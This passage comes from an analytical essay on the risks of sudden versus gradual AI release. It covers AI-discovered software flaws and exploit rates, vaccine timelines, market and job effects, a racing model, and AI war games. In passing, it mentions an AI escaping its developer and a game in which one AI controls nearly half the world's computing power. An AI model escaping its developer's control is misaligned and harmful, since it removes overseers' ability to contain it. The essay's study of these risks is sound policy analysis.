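Chan and colleagues think the last condition varies by field. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so they could accelerate together. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to make vaccines, distribute them and inject them one person at a time.

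#### Software flaws

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. By then, maintainers of the affected software had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. AI had made finding flaws much faster, but people still had to check each report, write a repair and make sure it didn't break anything else.

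A well-prepared organisation can respond quickly. That spring, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in its Firefox browser, all in a single release, Firefox 150. Shortly before, it had fixed 22 found by an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla has a professional security team, and Firefox updates itself on most users' computers. But a hospital scanner or a power station's control system may go years without an update, because its owner can't easily switch it off.

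Anthropic's models also got better at attacking software. The company tested whether they could turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, but the fix doesn't protect people who haven't installed the update. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

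AI agents may also be able to exploit what is left when a victim only partly cleans up after an attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in. RAND also points out that many tests use targets nobody is defending, and recommends adding active defenders. These tests may exaggerate what AI could do against a company whose staff were watching.

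This evidence supports giving defenders a head start, though it doesn't measure how many real attacks such head starts have prevented. A few weeks could make a large difference for software with a good security team and automatic updates, but even a year might be too short for old equipment.

#### Disease

A head start of weeks would do much less against a new disease. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it that December. Even if an AI had designed the vaccine instantly, people would have received it only days sooner, because trials and manufacturing took nearly all the time.

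AI might shorten some of those steps, for example by choosing better candidates or helping to run factories. But an outbreak that doubles every five days grows 64-fold in a month, so a defence that arrives a few months late can miss most of the epidemic. Countries would do better to prepare defences that work against many diseases, such as stocks of good masks and cleaner indoor air, before anyone releases a model that could help make a new disease. Chan and colleagues warn that models capable in biology could arrive before good safeguards against misuse.

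If the danger is misuse by customers, the harm comes from releasing the system. Theft of the weights also makes misuse possible, at least by the thief. An AI that escapes from its developer can do harm even if it is never released. Disclosure often helps defenders, as long as it doesn't include instructions for an attack.

### Markets, jobs and institutions

The third reason to fear a sudden release is that people make long-term plans assuming the world will change slowly. They take out mortgages, train for careers and lend money to companies. If a new model undermined many of these plans at once, people might all try to change them at the same time, while courts, schools and welfare systems took years to adjust.

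The clearest evidence comes from the stock market. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value after investors noticed DeepSeek's R1 and feared that AI would need fewer Nvidia chips. DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier, so the fall followed the spread of the news rather than the release itself. Nvidia's shares reached a new high within six months, and the wider economy carried on much as before. A one-day fall in one company's shares is weak evidence that a sudden release would cause a financial crisis, though a model that threatened the business of thousands of companies could do more lasting damage.

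There is even less evidence about jobs, but a rough calculation shows why speed would matter. American employers lay off about 1.7 million people a month, out of roughly 160 million workers. If AI eliminated 5% of jobs over ten years, that would add about 67,000 layoffs a month, a 4% increase that unemployment offices would hardly notice. If it eliminated the same jobs in one year, it would add about 670,000 a month, an increase of around 40%, which would look like a severe recession.

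A sudden release probably wouldn't cause immediate mass layoffs, because companies take time to reorganise. Even OpenAI's own staff took months to adopt its coding agent, despite having easy access to it. But AI that could do a whole job without any reorganisation might spread faster than earlier technology, though nobody has yet observed this across an economy.

The argument that a sudden release would destabilise institutions rests mostly on scenarios. A July 2026 RAND analysis suggests that firms or countries slightly better at withstanding AI-related disruption could lose the race to advanced AI and still pull ahead later. If so, a sudden arrival might harm the winner as much as its rivals, particularly if the winner adopted the technology first and most carelessly.

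Disclosing the model can alone move markets, because investors trade on expectations. The model can displace workers only once employers have access to it, and only as fast as they adopt it.

### How gradual release could make things worse

Gradual release gives people time to adjust, but it also shows competitors what is possible and gives them something to copy. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks, and Google announced its own chatbot the following February. A long series of releases can also give attackers new tools at every step, including some that defenders haven't prepared for.

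*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how a closer race can be more dangerous. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI isn't safe, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between them. With e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

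Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader's advantage be Δ. The weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It is therefore tempted to cut corners whenever Δ is less than es. To keep it from overtaking, the leader has to choose:

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

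If e is 1, the chance of disaster is 10% when the leader's advantage is 0.9 and 70% when it is 0.3. A developer that helps its rivals catch up by releasing its models may therefore have less room for caution.

More surprisingly, the paper finds that information can increase the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster for two versions of a two-team race. In the first, the teams are complete enemies (e = 1) and capability ranges from 0 to 2. In the second, they are half as hostile (e = 0.5) and capability ranges from 0 to 1.

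| What each team knows | Complete enemies, wide range of capability | Half as hostile, narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has to neglect safety to have any chance of winning, and stronger teams respond by cutting back on safety too. Learning about the rival increases the danger further in the first version but reduces it somewhat in the second, so the result doesn't mean that secrecy between rivals is always best. The safest case in both versions is also unrealistic, because a developer nearly always knows something about its own models.

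The model leaves out governments, sabotage and anything a team might learn about safety from earlier releases. Adding them could reverse the result. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts that shared knowledge of AI capabilities would usually make war less likely, because states could agree more easily about their relative strength. But it also says a country might become more worried and more dangerous if it discovered how far ahead its rival was.

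The effect probably depends on what kind of information a developer shares. News that it is two months from superintelligence could alarm its rivals, while proof that it has stopped a dangerous training run should reassure them. Test results about a model's failures are useful to everyone trying to make AI safe, and don't help rivals much in building the model.

### What war games have found

Nobody has lived through a fast takeoff, so researchers use games to see how officials and experts might behave. RAND has run the largest programme, Infinite Potential. According to Rich Girven, who works on it, RAND held 52 sessions in its first year or so, using nine crises and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. The players act as senior American officials and recommend a response to the president.

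*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach human-level AI within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company says it has already done so and wants the government's help. Much of the discussion was about whether either claim was true. Players who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

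These results fit the argument about preventive action, since the players' beliefs about the value of being first affected how much risk they would take with China. They also suggest that a sudden announcement could divide a government when it needed to act. But all the players were on the American side, and RAND told them about the Chinese programme. The exercise therefore couldn't test how Chinese leaders would have reacted, or whether American intelligence would have noticed the programme.

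Other RAND exercises concern accidents and misuse. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players stressed preparing before a crisis. Another *Infinite Potential* paper (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. All these exercises begin with a crisis their designers chose, so they can reveal gaps in a government's plans but not how likely the crisis is.

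Intelligence Rising is a game that typically has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and the companies developing AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that companies in the game generally race, and often stress safety to governments while giving it less priority internally. Government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman quote the game's developers, who explain that other states could see the deployment as a threat to their existence unless an earlier treaty protects their independence.

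This is the most direct support any of the games offers for the idea that rivals would strike first. But the findings come from the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years, not from a controlled experiment. The game's rules also make radically transformative AI possible, so players never have to decide whether it is real. Players also face no real consequences for starting a war.

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise lets players act as governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. In one game, a single AI had nearly half the world's computing power and was far ahead of the others while its developer kept it from the public. The public later got access to frontier AI, but this did little to change the outcome. One player thought public access might have mattered more if there had been a pause, and that China could have done better by pushing for a deal early. This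 is one player's account of one game, and another group might have played very differently.

A better test of the fifth premise would give similar groups the same breakthrough with different amounts of warning. Half could hear about it a year in advance, and the other half on the day it happened. In Two Moonshots, every group got the same two pieces of news in the same order, so we can't tell from the results whether more warning would have made the players calmer or only given them more time to race.
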